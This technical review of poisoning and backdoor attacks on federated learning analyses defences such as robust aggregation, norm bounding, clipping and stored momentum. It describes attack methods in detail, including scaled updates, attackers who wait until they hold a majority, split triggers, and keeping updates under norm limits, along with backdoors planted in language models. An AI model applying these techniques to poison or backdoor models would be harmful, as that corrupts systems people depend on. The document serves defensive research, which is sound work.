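Avoiding malicious majorities does not remove the attacker's influence. Even a tolerated minority leaves an error that further training cannot remove. Allouah and colleagues prove that, with a good robust rule, this remaining error is at most proportional to

$$\alpha \left( \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2 \right)$$

Here σ² measures the random noise in each training step on a device, K is the number of steps a device takes before sending its update, and ζ² measures how much the data differs between honest devices. Noise and data differences matter because malicious updates can look like normal variation between honest updates. Taking more local steps averages out some of the noise but does not reduce the differences in data between devices.

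The server can bring α closer to 20%, but not below it, by drawing more devices, because the malicious share of a round then stays closer to the population's 20%. With 57 devices per round, the condition above requires the robust rule to tolerate 28 malicious ones, or 49%. With 186 devices, it must tolerate 65, or 35%, and with 1,000 devices, 261, or 26%. Increasing the round from 57 to 186 devices therefore lowers the bound on the error by 29%, while increasing it from 186 to 1,000 lowers the bound by only another 25%.

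In ordinary federated learning, by contrast, the leading error term keeps shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nT}$ as the rounds get larger.

Allouah and colleagues therefore define a second threshold, beyond which the remaining error is within a constant factor of the best that any method of this type can achieve:

$$n_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{ \frac{1}{(1/2 - q)^2},\ \frac{3}{q} \right\} \ln\frac{4T}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 2$$

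With 20% malicious devices, the larger of the two terms is 3/0.2 = 15. Multiplying by 12.2 and rounding up gives 184, so the threshold is 186 devices. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the two formulas give the following minimum round sizes:

| Malicious share of population | Devices per round for convergence | Devices per round for near-optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
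| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The near-optimal threshold is highest when malicious devices are rarest because the best achievable error is proportional to q. If only 1% of devices are malicious, getting close to that error requires a malicious share near 1% in every round, and the share fluctuates far too much for that when a round has only a few dozen devices. The absolute error is still much smaller than with 20% malicious devices.

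### Why very small rounds must fail

If a fraction q of the devices is malicious, the chance that all n devices drawn in a round are malicious is about qⁿ. With three devices per round and q = 0.2, this is 0.8%, so the server should expect four entirely malicious rounds in 500. With one device per round, the probability of never drawing a malicious device in 500 rounds is 0.8⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸. To keep entirely malicious rounds unlikely, n has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

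Allouah and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed malicious share and a large enough population, the risk exceeds ε whenever

$$n < \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(3\varepsilon)\big)}{D(1/2,\,q) + 2} - 1$$

In the running example, this rules out only rounds of three or fewer devices, while 57 devices are known to suffice. But both bounds grow with the logarithm of T, so no valid minimum round size can grow more slowly.

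An algorithm that draws devices uniformly will fail in rounds this small only if it evaluates each round by that round's own updates and has no other protection when malicious devices outnumber honest ones. Allouah and colleagues conclude too broadly that all algorithms that draw devices uniformly will fail in such rounds.

In an earlier analysis, Data and Diggavi (2021) avoided the problem by assuming that malicious devices always make up less than a third of the round. When rounds are small and drawn at random, malicious devices will eventually make up a third or more of one.

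### Where training failed in experiments

To look for a threshold in practice, Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 150 devices, 30 of them malicious. They repeated the 500-round training with different numbers of devices drawn per round. Training failed whenever the server drew fewer than 30 devices per round.

That is about half of the 57 that the formula requires, as expected from a cautious bound. But malicious majorities probably do not explain all the failures. When each round draws 20 devices from a population of 150, the chance of even one malicious majority in 500 rounds is only about 9%, or about 43% if ties are included. Rounds in which the attacker controls just under half the devices may also do damage, particularly because the robust rule in this test had to tolerate the largest possible malicious minority.

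A second set of experiments used 150 devices, 15 of them malicious. The computed minimum was 26 devices per round for 500 rounds on FEMNIST, and 29 for 1,500 rounds on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Allouah and colleagues used these round sizes to test training against four attacks. They also varied the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35, making each step smaller to compensate, and found that more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. This fits the formula, in which a larger K reduces the noise that can mask malicious updates.

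### Waiting until enough updates have arrived

If too few devices are available for a round, the server can wait for more. Maric and Abbas tested this with 200 simulated devices, 15% of them malicious. Each device was available 3% of the time, so an average of six took part in a round. The malicious devices reversed the sign of their updates, and the server combined all the updates by taking their median. Rounds with few devices repeatedly degraded the model.

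Discarding every round with fewer than eight updates removed these disturbances but slowed training, because many rounds were that small. Collecting updates over several rounds until there were eight also removed the disturbances, and training ran at almost its original speed.

Even in a group of eight, malicious devices can form a majority by chance. If 15% of devices are malicious, this happens in about 0.3% of random groups, so it is more likely than not to happen at least once in 300 rounds. The results were therefore probably smooth partly because the attack was mild, since a reversed update is no larger than an honest one. Waiting for 57 updates would be safer, but in this system it would take nine or ten rounds, and the oldest updates would be based on an outdated model.

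### Clipping how much the gradient may change

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that malicious majorities will happen and limit the damage. In their method, the server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds, the drawn devices do not send a new gradient. Each one sends the difference $d_k$ between its gradient at the current model and its gradient at the previous one. The server shrinks any difference that is too long and adds the robust combination to its estimate:

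$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \text{Agg}\Big(\big\{\text{clip}_{\lambda}(d_k)\big\}_{k \in S_t}\Big), \qquad \text{clip}_{\lambda}(d) = \min\left(1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert d\rVert}\right) d$$

This applies norm bounding to changes in the gradient. The limit λ is a constant times the distance the model moved in the last step. If the model has barely moved, an honest device's gradient should barely have changed, so the server has no reason to accept a large difference.

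Suppose the model has one parameter, the running estimate is 0.50, the last step moved the parameter by 0.1, and the constant is 2. The limit is then 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If honest devices report a change of −0.1, the estimate becomes 0.40. A malicious majority that reports −1,000 can lower it only to 0.30, which still has the right sign. As training converges, the steps become shorter, so the limit shrinks.

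The error persists because later rounds add to the same estimate. The server therefore draws a larger round at random intervals, in which every device calculates its gradient from scratch on all its records, and the result replaces the running estimate. Malinovsky and colleagues prove that, with these two elements, training converges even if the ordinary rounds consist of a single device that may be malicious. With heterogeneous data, it converges only to within some distance of a solution, as other robust methods do.

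The larger rounds are a problem for big populations because the proof requires each round to be so large that malicious devices could not exceed the tolerated share even if the server drew all of them. With a million phones, 200,000 of them malicious, a round would need more than 400,000 phones. Allouah and colleagues calculate that a round of a few hundred would almost always contain enough honest devices, but the proof requires every round to contain enough.

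In the main experiment, 15 honest and five malicious devices trained a simple classifier, with four devices drawn in each round. Malicious devices form a majority in about 3% of such rounds, and Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack to exploit them. The malicious devices behaved honestly while in the minority and pushed the model back towards its starting point whenever they had a majority. The model stayed near its starting point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. However, every device had access to the same complete dataset, which is the easiest case.

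For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues recommend a simpler version that clips the difference between each device's momentum (a running average of its recent gradients) and the server's previous estimate. On MNIST digits with heterogeneous data, this version did at least as well as the same method without clipping, but it has no proof.

Allouah and colleagues criticise the size of the remaining error in the theory for clipped differences. This error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the larger rounds. To keep the total computation comparable with ordinary training, that frequency must be about one divided by the number of records on a device. With 500 records per device, the proven bound on the error is about 500 times larger than necessary, though the actual error may be much smaller.

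*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) raises a second objection. It argues that the method needs full gradients or very large batches, which are inefficient for deep neural networks. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) partly answers this by analyzing versions that do without full gradients. It is a doctoral thesis by the method's lead developer, whose name has two spellings.

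### Reusing the last updates of absent devices

Otsuka and colleagues prevent the malicious majority from reaching the robust rule. The server stores one momentum vector for every device in the population. In each round it refreshes the vectors of the drawn devices, then combines all N vectors, old and new. If 20% of the population is malicious, 20% of the vectors are malicious in every round, whichever devices are drawn.

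The server draws each device independently with probability p. With $m_k$ for the stored vector of device k, $g_k$ for its new gradient and β for a weight between 0 and 1, a round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current model to the drawn devices.
2. Each drawn device calculates a gradient on a small batch of its records, updates its vector to $(1 - \beta p)\,m_k + \beta g_k$ and sends it to the server.
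3. For every other device, the server fades the stored vector to $(1 - \beta p)\,m_k$.
4. The server applies a robust rule to all N vectors and moves the model in the resulting direction.

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a stored vector loses 9% of its length per round, so about 39% is left after ten rounds, the average time until a device's next turn. The weights on the old vector and the new gradient add up to 1 only on average, because a new gradient arrives in a fraction p of the rounds. Leaving each old vector unchanged until the server draws its device would give the same average but more random variation, because the weight on the old vector would depend on whether the device was drawn.

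Otsuka and colleagues tested the method by training a neural network on CIFAR-10 across 25 devices, five of them malicious. At 10% participation, a round had two or three devices on average, and malicious devices outnumbered honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Ordinary robust training collapsed within the first pass through the data, with or without momentum. Training with the simplified version of clipped differences did not collapse this early but was less accurate, and with heterogeneous data it was unstable and sometimes failed badly. Stored momentum gave the highest final accuracy in most settings across five attacks.

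These results used a robust rule called centred clipping, and stored momentum performed poorly with some other robust rules. Otsuka and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against the stored vectors. Such an attack seems worth testing, because a malicious vector keeps influencing the model in rounds when the server has not drawn its device.

The proof covers a far smaller share of malicious devices than the 20% in the experiment. It allows fewer than 0.2% at 10% participation, in the simplest case without noise and for a robust rule with the constant that Otsuka and colleagues use as an example. The proof also assumes that every device takes part in the first round.

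Otsuka and colleagues criticize Allouah and colleagues' approach for needing too many devices per round to save much communication, offering no help once a malicious majority occurs, and lacking momentum, which robust training needs against attacks that hide within normal variation. The first criticism is fair for 25 devices but not for a million. Allouah and colleagues had already explained that they left out momentum because a device can average its gradients over many rounds only if the server keeps drawing it, which rarely happens in a large population.

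### What stored updates would require on phones

Storage grows with the total number of devices. For a million devices and a model with ten million parameters, at four bytes per number, the vectors take up 40 terabytes. For the 8.5 million phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model, vectors of the same size would take up 340 terabytes. The server would also have to run its robust rule over all the vectors in every round, instead of a few thousand. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that memory could become a problem at scale and suggest compressing the vectors.

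Compression would not help with the many phones that take part only once. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), even when a device does return, many rounds have usually passed, and information saved from its last turn is likely to be out of date and to slow training. That warning is about information stored on devices, but a vector stored on the server goes out of date just as fast. In the Japanese example, the vectors would often be more than 1,000 rounds old.

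Devices that have not yet taken part are a further difficulty, because their stored vectors start at zero and a median of mostly zeros is zero. If the server drew 6,500 of 8.5 million phones at random in each round, about 900 rounds would pass before half of them had taken part, and until then a median would not change the model. The server could leave out unseen phones, but then the first rounds would have no more protection than the drawn devices alone provide. The server would also need to recognise each returning phone, which cross-device systems usually cannot do.

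For 25 organisations or satellites, the same vectors would take one gigabyte, so stored momentum is practical in small populations. These are also the populations that cannot draw 57 devices per round. Phone systems need stored momentum less because their rounds are larger. A system that draws 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds meets Allouah and colleagues' first threshold even if 46% of the population is malicious, provided that the draw is random and malicious phones are no more likely to take part than honest ones.

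## How much harm can a few rarely selected devices do?

If 0.1% of devices are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, most rounds contain no malicious device. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, so about 24 rounds out of 500 will contain one. A malicious majority is practically impossible at these numbers, so any harm has to come from rounds in which honest devices heavily outnumber malicious ones.

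Random sampling makes the poisoned updates intermittent but doesn't lower their average share. Over 500 rounds the server receives 25,000 updates, of which about 25, or 0.1%, come from malicious devices. The share would be the same if every device took part in every round. When a malicious device is selected, its update has 2% of the weight in that round. The honest devices then have about 20 rounds, on average, to undo the damage before a malicious device is selected again.

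Larger rounds make these pauses rare. Google's Japanese keyboard model trained on 6,500 phones per round. If 0.1% of phones were malicious, a round would include six or seven of them on average, and only four or five of the 3,000 rounds would include none. Each malicious phone would have much less weight than in a smaller round, so their average share of the weight would still be 0.1%.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

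In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that federated learning on phones resists attacks on overall accuracy well, even if the server simply averages the devices' updates. Earlier experiments had typically used 50 to 100 devices, all active in every round, with 20% to 50% malicious.

They proposed much lower limits. An attacker who only falsifies records might reach up to 0.1% of devices. One who manipulates updates might reach up to 0.01%, because that requires breaking into the phone's software, which is harder. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, these limits would still mean a million phones for the first attacker and 100,000 for the second.

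In their experiments, the data-poisoning attacker flips labels once, before training starts, and never sees the shared model. The model-poisoning attacker sees the current model whenever the server selects a malicious device. That device adjusts the model's parameters to increase the error on honest data, then scales its update up to the largest size the server will accept. A server that takes a plain average accepts any size, so the attacker can multiply the update by a number like 10²⁰.

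Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both on handwriting (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). Training lasted 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 on the others. With plain averaging, they summarised the results as follows:

| Dataset | Devices | Drawn per round | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
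| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning did little damage. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, however, because the paper reports losses of two points from data poisoning and ten from model poisoning in one place, but about five and two in another.

The model-poisoning results are harder to interpret. A share of 0.01% is 3.4 devices out of 34,000, half a device out of 5,000 and a tenth of a device out of 1,000. The paper does not explain how the simulation handled these fractions. If each drawn device had a 0.01% chance of being malicious, the server would have received only two or three malicious updates during all of training on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, and one or two on Purchase.

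These losses also look small because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. They note that, under plain averaging, a single malicious device prevents all further learning once the server selects it. The figures for model poisoning therefore probably show the model's accuracy before that happened. An operator who noticed the collapse could restore an earlier copy of the model, but would soon face the next malicious update.

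This problem gets worse as more phones take part in each round. With 6,500 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones malicious, nearly half of all rounds would include a malicious phone, and an unprotected model would probably collapse within the first few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found in their tests that model poisoning did more damage under plain averaging when more devices were selected. Their results support relying on plain averaging against falsified records, but not against manipulated updates.

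They also simulated 50 organisations that each train on many people's records. Data poisoning had hardly any effect there, whether the attacker spread false records over all the organisations or concentrated them in a few.

### Limiting the length of updates

Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, prevents any single update from destroying the model. With this defense, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy losses of at most one percentage point from every attack within the limits they considered practical. In most settings, the loss stayed below one point even when 1% of devices were malicious.

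A short calculation shows why. Let τ be the longest update that the server accepts, q the malicious share of the population, n the number of devices per round and T the number of rounds. One malicious update can move the average by at most τ/n. The server receives about qnT malicious updates during training, so together they can move the model by at most

$$qnT \cdot \frac{\tau}{n} = qT\tau$$

on average. With q = 0.1% and T = 500, this is half of τ. Honest devices could move the model twice as far in a single round if their updates all pointed the same way.

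The number of devices per round cancels out, since a larger round has more malicious devices but gives each less weight. This fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that round size made no noticeable difference to any attack except model poisoning under plain averaging.

The harm also depends on the number of training rounds. When Shejwalkar and colleagues extended training to 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of devices sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell by up to five points under norm bounding. It did not fall under Multi-Krum, which averages the updates most similar to one another, or under the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. They still favoured norm bounding because it needs little computation, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 devices.

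The formula covers only the direct effect of malicious updates on the model. It leaves out how honest devices respond once the model has shifted, and how far the model has to move before it does something harmful. To lower accuracy on every input, an attacker must constantly counteract the honest devices' updates, while a backdoor may need only a small change that no other device's data works to reverse.

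### Limiting the number of records

A device that trains on more records takes more steps, so its update is usually longer. In the FEMNIST test, an honest device had about 20 records and went through them five times in batches of ten, which makes ten steps. Each malicious device had 20,000 records with flipped labels and took 10,000 steps. Shejwalkar and colleagues pooled the malicious devices' records and added noise to make enough new ones. On CIFAR-10, they gave each malicious device 50,000 false pictures, as many as in the real training set.

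They doubt that a phone could process so much in one round, and consider 100 times the average honest device's records a realistic maximum. Up to that amount, they report negligible losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 1% of devices malicious, even under plain averaging. They conclude that capping each device's records would be a simple and effective defence against this kind of data poisoning. They also describe 1,000 times the average as harmless, though the table above shows losses of 1.5 to 2 points at that amount.

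In the classic system, the training software on the device has to enforce the cap. Like record sampling, the cap therefore stops only attackers who haven't modified that software. In Google's newer system, the protected server hardware could count the records instead.

More data on honest devices also helps limit the damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that robust rules stopped almost all the damage from 1% malicious devices when honest devices held an average of 50 pictures on CIFAR-10 or 200 characters on FEMNIST. They suggest a server could also set a minimum number of records per device. But that would exclude people who don't use their phones much.

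### How far these results reach

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are informed guesses. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, took them from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measurements of real attacks. They also assume that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts. They argue that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but an operator who does not know how many of its devices are fake cannot take reassurance from their results.

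The models were small by current standards, and the largest was a nine-layer image classifier. The researchers studied attacks on overall accuracy partly because a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company with competitors. Two of the three losses from model poisoning in the table are larger than that.

The most important limitation of the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues is that it tested only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight participants planted a next-word backdoor by manipulating their updates. Those eight were 0.01% of the population, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Getting the same result by poisoning records took 400 participants, or 0.5% of the population, which is five times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues give for data poisoning.

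### Random turns against guaranteed turns

Many backdoor experiments include the attacker in every round. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a real server doesn't guarantee the attacker a place. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compared guaranteed and random selection on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 devices per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s.

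In one version of the attack, exactly one malicious device took part in every round. In the other, 3.3% of all devices were malicious and the server selected devices at random, so a round included one malicious device on average. About 36% of such rounds contain no malicious device, and 26% contain two or more. The attack worked slightly better with exactly one malicious device in every round, but the results were similar.

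The number of malicious devices mattered more. At 0.33%, or one malicious device taking part every ten rounds, the backdoor was much less effective, and Sun and colleagues concluded that success declines once the malicious share falls below 1%. Their backdoor was hard to implant, though, because honest devices held correctly labelled 7s, and training on those images counteracted the attack. Honest training doesn't counteract a trigger in this way if the trigger never appears in honest data.

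In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) made the comparison with a trigger of this kind, four short bars in the corner of a picture. They used 100 devices, four of them malicious, selected ten per round, and started from models that honest devices had already trained. The malicious devices did not scale up their updates.

In the guaranteed version, all four malicious devices took part in each of 20 rounds, sending 80 updates. In the random version, the server drew them like any other device for 200 rounds, so they also sent about 80 on average. The malicious devices then left, and training continued for 100 honest rounds. The attack success rates, averaged over five repetitions, were:

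| Dataset and network | Guaranteed turns: end of attack | Guaranteed turns: 100 rounds later | Random turns: end of attack | Random turns: 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 32.0% | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 87.6% | 35.1% | 81.1% | 60.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.5% | 43.7% | 94.4% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 95.8% | 30.0% | 92.0% | 67.3% |

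Random turns spread the same number of malicious updates over ten times as many rounds as guaranteed turns did. The resulting backdoor was slightly weaker but lasted much longer. This may be because a backdoor that forms while honest devices are also training has to be compatible with their updates. The result fits the earlier finding on language models that concentrating poisoned documents in fewer batches made them less effective.

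Experiments that guarantee the attacker turns can therefore overstate or understate the danger. With the same malicious share and number of rounds, they give the attacker more updates than random sampling would. With the same total number of malicious updates, they can underestimate how long the backdoor survives.

### What more attackers add

In 2020, Chulin Xie and colleagues introduced the "distributed backdoor attack", which splits a trigger among several malicious devices. If there are four, each trains on a quarter of the trigger, and the finished model responds to the full trigger. They reported that this worked better and lasted longer than a single attacker using the full trigger. Lian and colleagues point out that this comparison not only split the trigger but also increased the number of attackers from one to four.

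They separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger in 875 training runs, which included a version where four attackers all use the full trigger. Going from one attacker to several raised the success rate in every repetition. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting, and was largest with 14 attackers. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally well.

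When Lian and colleagues imitated the original experiment, a single device that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four devices that attacked once each. The number of malicious turns seems to matter more than the number of devices taking them. Random sampling therefore helps mainly by limiting how many turns an attacker gets. An operator can limit them further by not letting the same device return too soon, provided the server can recognise it.

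Splitting the trigger helped or hurt the attack depending on where the attackers placed the pieces. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10, four bars close together did 9.6 points worse than the full trigger, but the same bars in the image's four corners did 16.6 points better. Models trained on pieces also responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of their response to the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. A test that checks only the full trigger can therefore miss partial triggers that also work.

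The *BackFed* tests, in which 10% of devices were malicious and the server selected devices at random, showed a larger disadvantage for splitting. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger reached 37.8% success, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary patch. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. *BackFed* attributes this to the pieces no longer arriving together, as they did in the original experiment, which put all four attackers into the same rounds. Too little local training may also contribute. In tests by Lian and colleagues, split triggers often failed on small networks when attackers made two passes through their data, but worked as well as full ones with six.

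### How much poison a long run delivers

In the random version of the test by Lian and colleagues, a single attacker among 100 devices was selected about 20 times in 200 rounds and reached a success rate of 51.5% on CIFAR-10. In the formula for norm bounding, the total push depends on the malicious share of devices times the number of rounds, which here is 1% × 200 = 2. If 0.1% of devices were malicious over the 3,000 rounds of Google's keyboard model, the product would be 3.

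By this crude measure, a long production run gives an attacker with 0.1% of devices at least as much total influence as that single attacker had. The backdoor might not work as well, though, because honest training also continues for 3,000 rounds and may erase the backdoor faster than the weaker attack can build it up. The decline Sun and colleagues saw below 1% suggests that this matters. Neither they nor Lian and colleagues tested a share of 0.1% over thousands of rounds, so the most realistic case for phones remains uncertain.

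A patient attacker can get around norm bounding by keeping each update within the limit. In *BackFed*, norm bounding cut the success rate of a one-off attack with scaled-up updates from 99.4% to zero on CIFAR-10. Against repeated updates of ordinary size, it only lowered the rate from 58.2% to 48.9%, and on FEMNIST it made no real difference. Lian and colleagues used norm bounding and also added a little random noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. The backdoor still worked 71.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 66.2% on Fashion-MNIST, although the combination stopped it on MNIST.

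Sun and colleagues had better results with a tighter limit on update length. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on normal accuracy, even with one attacker in every round, but a limit of 5 was not enough by itself. Their attackers had to fit a large, boosted update under the limit, whereas the attackers in the two newer studies did not scale up their updates.

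Researchers disagree about how widely companies use norm bounding. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that deployed systems used only plain averaging, while *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes norm bounding as widely adopted in industry.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest training gradually erases most backdoors, so an attacker whose devices are rarely selected needs a backdoor that survives from one selection to the next. If 0.1% of devices are malicious and each round selects 50 at random, a malicious device is selected about once every 20 rounds on average. Most backdoors in the experiments lasted longer than that once established, but those attackers had far more devices to establish them with.

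Wen and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to survive later honest updates, on a server that used norm bounding. The attacker sent 100 malicious updates at random times during the first 500 rounds. These were 0.5% of the 20,000 updates in all of training, but a larger share of the updates sent during the attack. At the end of training the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an earlier method.

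*BackFed* measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack during which its success rate stays above 50%. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 honest rounds. Under plain averaging, a backdoor triggered by an ordinary patch lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on FEMNIST. A backdoor that used rare inputs instead of a patch lasted 198 rounds on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 its average success rate never reached 50%, so its lifespan was zero.

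Triggers that the attacker had optimised for the model lasted for all 299 rounds measured on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker evidence of lasting poison than it seems. One of these triggers made the model predict the target class up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, because it resembled natural features of that class. It could therefore pass the 50% threshold even if honest training had removed all effects of the poisoning.

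In *BackFed*, a larger server step size let the backdoor take hold faster but also let honest updates erase it faster, while a small step of 0.1 slowed both. *BackFed* recommends a step between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. For an attacker selected once every 20 rounds, having the backdoor erased quickly would probably be a greater obstacle than having it take hold slowly, but the experiments did not test attackers selected so rarely.

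Many studies never measured whether a backdoor persists after the attack ends. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several devices together, and 12 of them reported no period of purely honest training after the attack. A high success rate while malicious updates are still arriving doesn't show that the backdoor will last once they stop. One study that did measure persistence reported 99.5% success on MNIST after 120 honest rounds, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on a set of traffic signs. Another reported 86.7% after 100 rounds, but this was the best of three attempts.

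Papers often don't report how frequently malicious devices took part, either. Lian and colleagues also examined 15 papers that used the distributed backdoor attack to evaluate other methods, and eight did not state whether the attackers had guaranteed turns. Without this information, a reader cannot tell from a figure such as "4% malicious devices" how many malicious updates the server received.

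### Tests on language models

The *BackFed* tests include fine-tuning a small language model, ALBERT, to judge whether tweets are positive or negative. The data came from 660,120 users, with 50 devices per round. The malicious devices, 10% of the total, falsified all their records and scaled up their updates. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 honest rounds that followed. Ordinary accuracy dropped by more than three points when the attack began.

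A next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments was equally vulnerable. Its backdoor's success rate fell by less than one percentage point over the last 50 honest rounds. Word-prediction backdoors faded far less than image backdoors, perhaps because honest users almost never type the trigger sentence, so training on their data does little to remove the backdoor.

Norm bounding appears to make such attacks much harder. Wen and colleagues attacked another next-word predictor on Reddit data while the server limited the length of updates. When the attacker took part in 50 consecutive rounds, their method averaged 29% success after the first attack, compared with 12% for the earlier method. Success was lower than in *BackFed*, but the models and measurements also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction is due to norm bounding.

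Both sets of experiments gave the attacker far more than a 0.1% share would. ALBERT also has fewer than 20 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in current language models. Lian and colleagues' list of open problems includes triggers made up of several pieces of text in language models that many devices fine-tune together to follow instructions.

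## How does a server recognise a poisoned update?

An update is a list of numbers, and nothing in it marks it as poisoned. The server can use anomaly detection to look for updates that differ from what an honest device would probably send, or robust aggregation to combine updates so that unusual ones have little effect. Both usually require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

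Suppose a model has one parameter and five devices send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10, the last from a malicious device. The honest updates average 1.05, but the malicious one pulls the average of all five up to 2.84. The server has several ways to bring the result back towards 1:

| What the server does | Result |
|---|---|
| Averages all five updates | 2.84 |
| Shrinks any update above 2 down to 2, then averages | 1.24 |
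| Takes the median | 1.1 |
| Drops the highest and the lowest, then averages the rest (trimmed mean) | 1.1 |
| Identifies the 10 as malicious, discards it and averages the rest | 1.05 |

Only the last method has to identify the attacker. The trimmed mean drops both the 0.9 from an honest device and the 10 from the attacker, without the server deciding which is which. If the server does identify a malicious device, it can exclude that device from later rounds, and somebody can investigate. But it may exclude an honest device by mistake. And if the server can't recognise a phone when it returns, as in most cross-device systems, it can exclude the phone only from the current round.

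### What to measure and what counts as normal

A detector measures properties of each update, such as its length, its direction, its distance from other updates or the behaviour of the model it produces. It compares them with a baseline for normal updates, which can be what most devices send, an update the server trusts or the same device's earlier updates. The server can then reject an outlier, shrink it or give it less weight.

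Deciding what counts as normal is hard even with one number per device. A common rule flags any value more than a set number of standard deviations above the average. In the example, the average is 2.84 and the standard deviation is 3.58, so the malicious value of 10 is just under two standard deviations above the average. A limit of two would let it through because the malicious value itself raised both the average and the standard deviation.

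Making the update more extreme doesn't help the server. If a share α of the devices send the same extreme value and all the others agree with one another, the extreme value is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

standard deviations above the average. With 10% of devices malicious this comes to exactly three, so a limit of three catches nobody. Measuring from the median works better. The median in the example is 1.1 and the median distance from it is 0.1, so the 10 is 89 times as far away as a typical update.

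### Limiting an update's length

Norm bounding measures only an update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. It shortens long updates without changing their direction, using the same clipping formula that Malinovsky and colleagues apply to changes in the gradient. It doesn't require honest devices to have similar data or to be in the majority, but it only limits the harm from each malicious update. It therefore works best when malicious devices are rare and need long updates to succeed.

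The right limit on an update's length depends on the model. If every parameter changes by 0.001, the update has length 1 in a model with a million parameters and length 10 in one with a hundred million. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the handwritten-digit experiment of Sun and colleagues and found that the backdoor worked 7% of the time with a limit of 3 and 37% with a limit of 5. Adding a little random noise to the model lowered the 37% to 16%. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 10 cut the backdoor's success from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy, and adding noise cut it to 14%. The same limit was much less effective on Reddit comments, where three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time.

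### Taking the middle value of each parameter

For a model with many parameters, the server can take the median of each parameter separately. To calculate a trimmed mean, it drops a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. If $U_j$ is the set of devices whose values for parameter j remain, the result for that parameter is

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{k \in U_j} \Delta_{k,j}$$

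In the example, β is 20%, so one value is removed from each end. The median works only if fewer than half of the devices are malicious. The trimmed mean works only if the malicious share is at most β, which the operator has to set without knowing the true share.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) worked out how much error remains. With n devices holding r records each, all from the same distribution, and a malicious share α, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

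$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, which is about as low as any method can achieve. The median adds a further term of 1/r but needs weaker assumptions about the data. With 1,000 devices, 100 of them malicious, and 100 records per device, the first term is 0.01, the second is 0.003 and the median's extra term is 0.01. With 10,000 records per device, the extra term falls to 0.0001, a tenth of the first. The median's disadvantage therefore matters mainly when devices hold little data, as phones often do.

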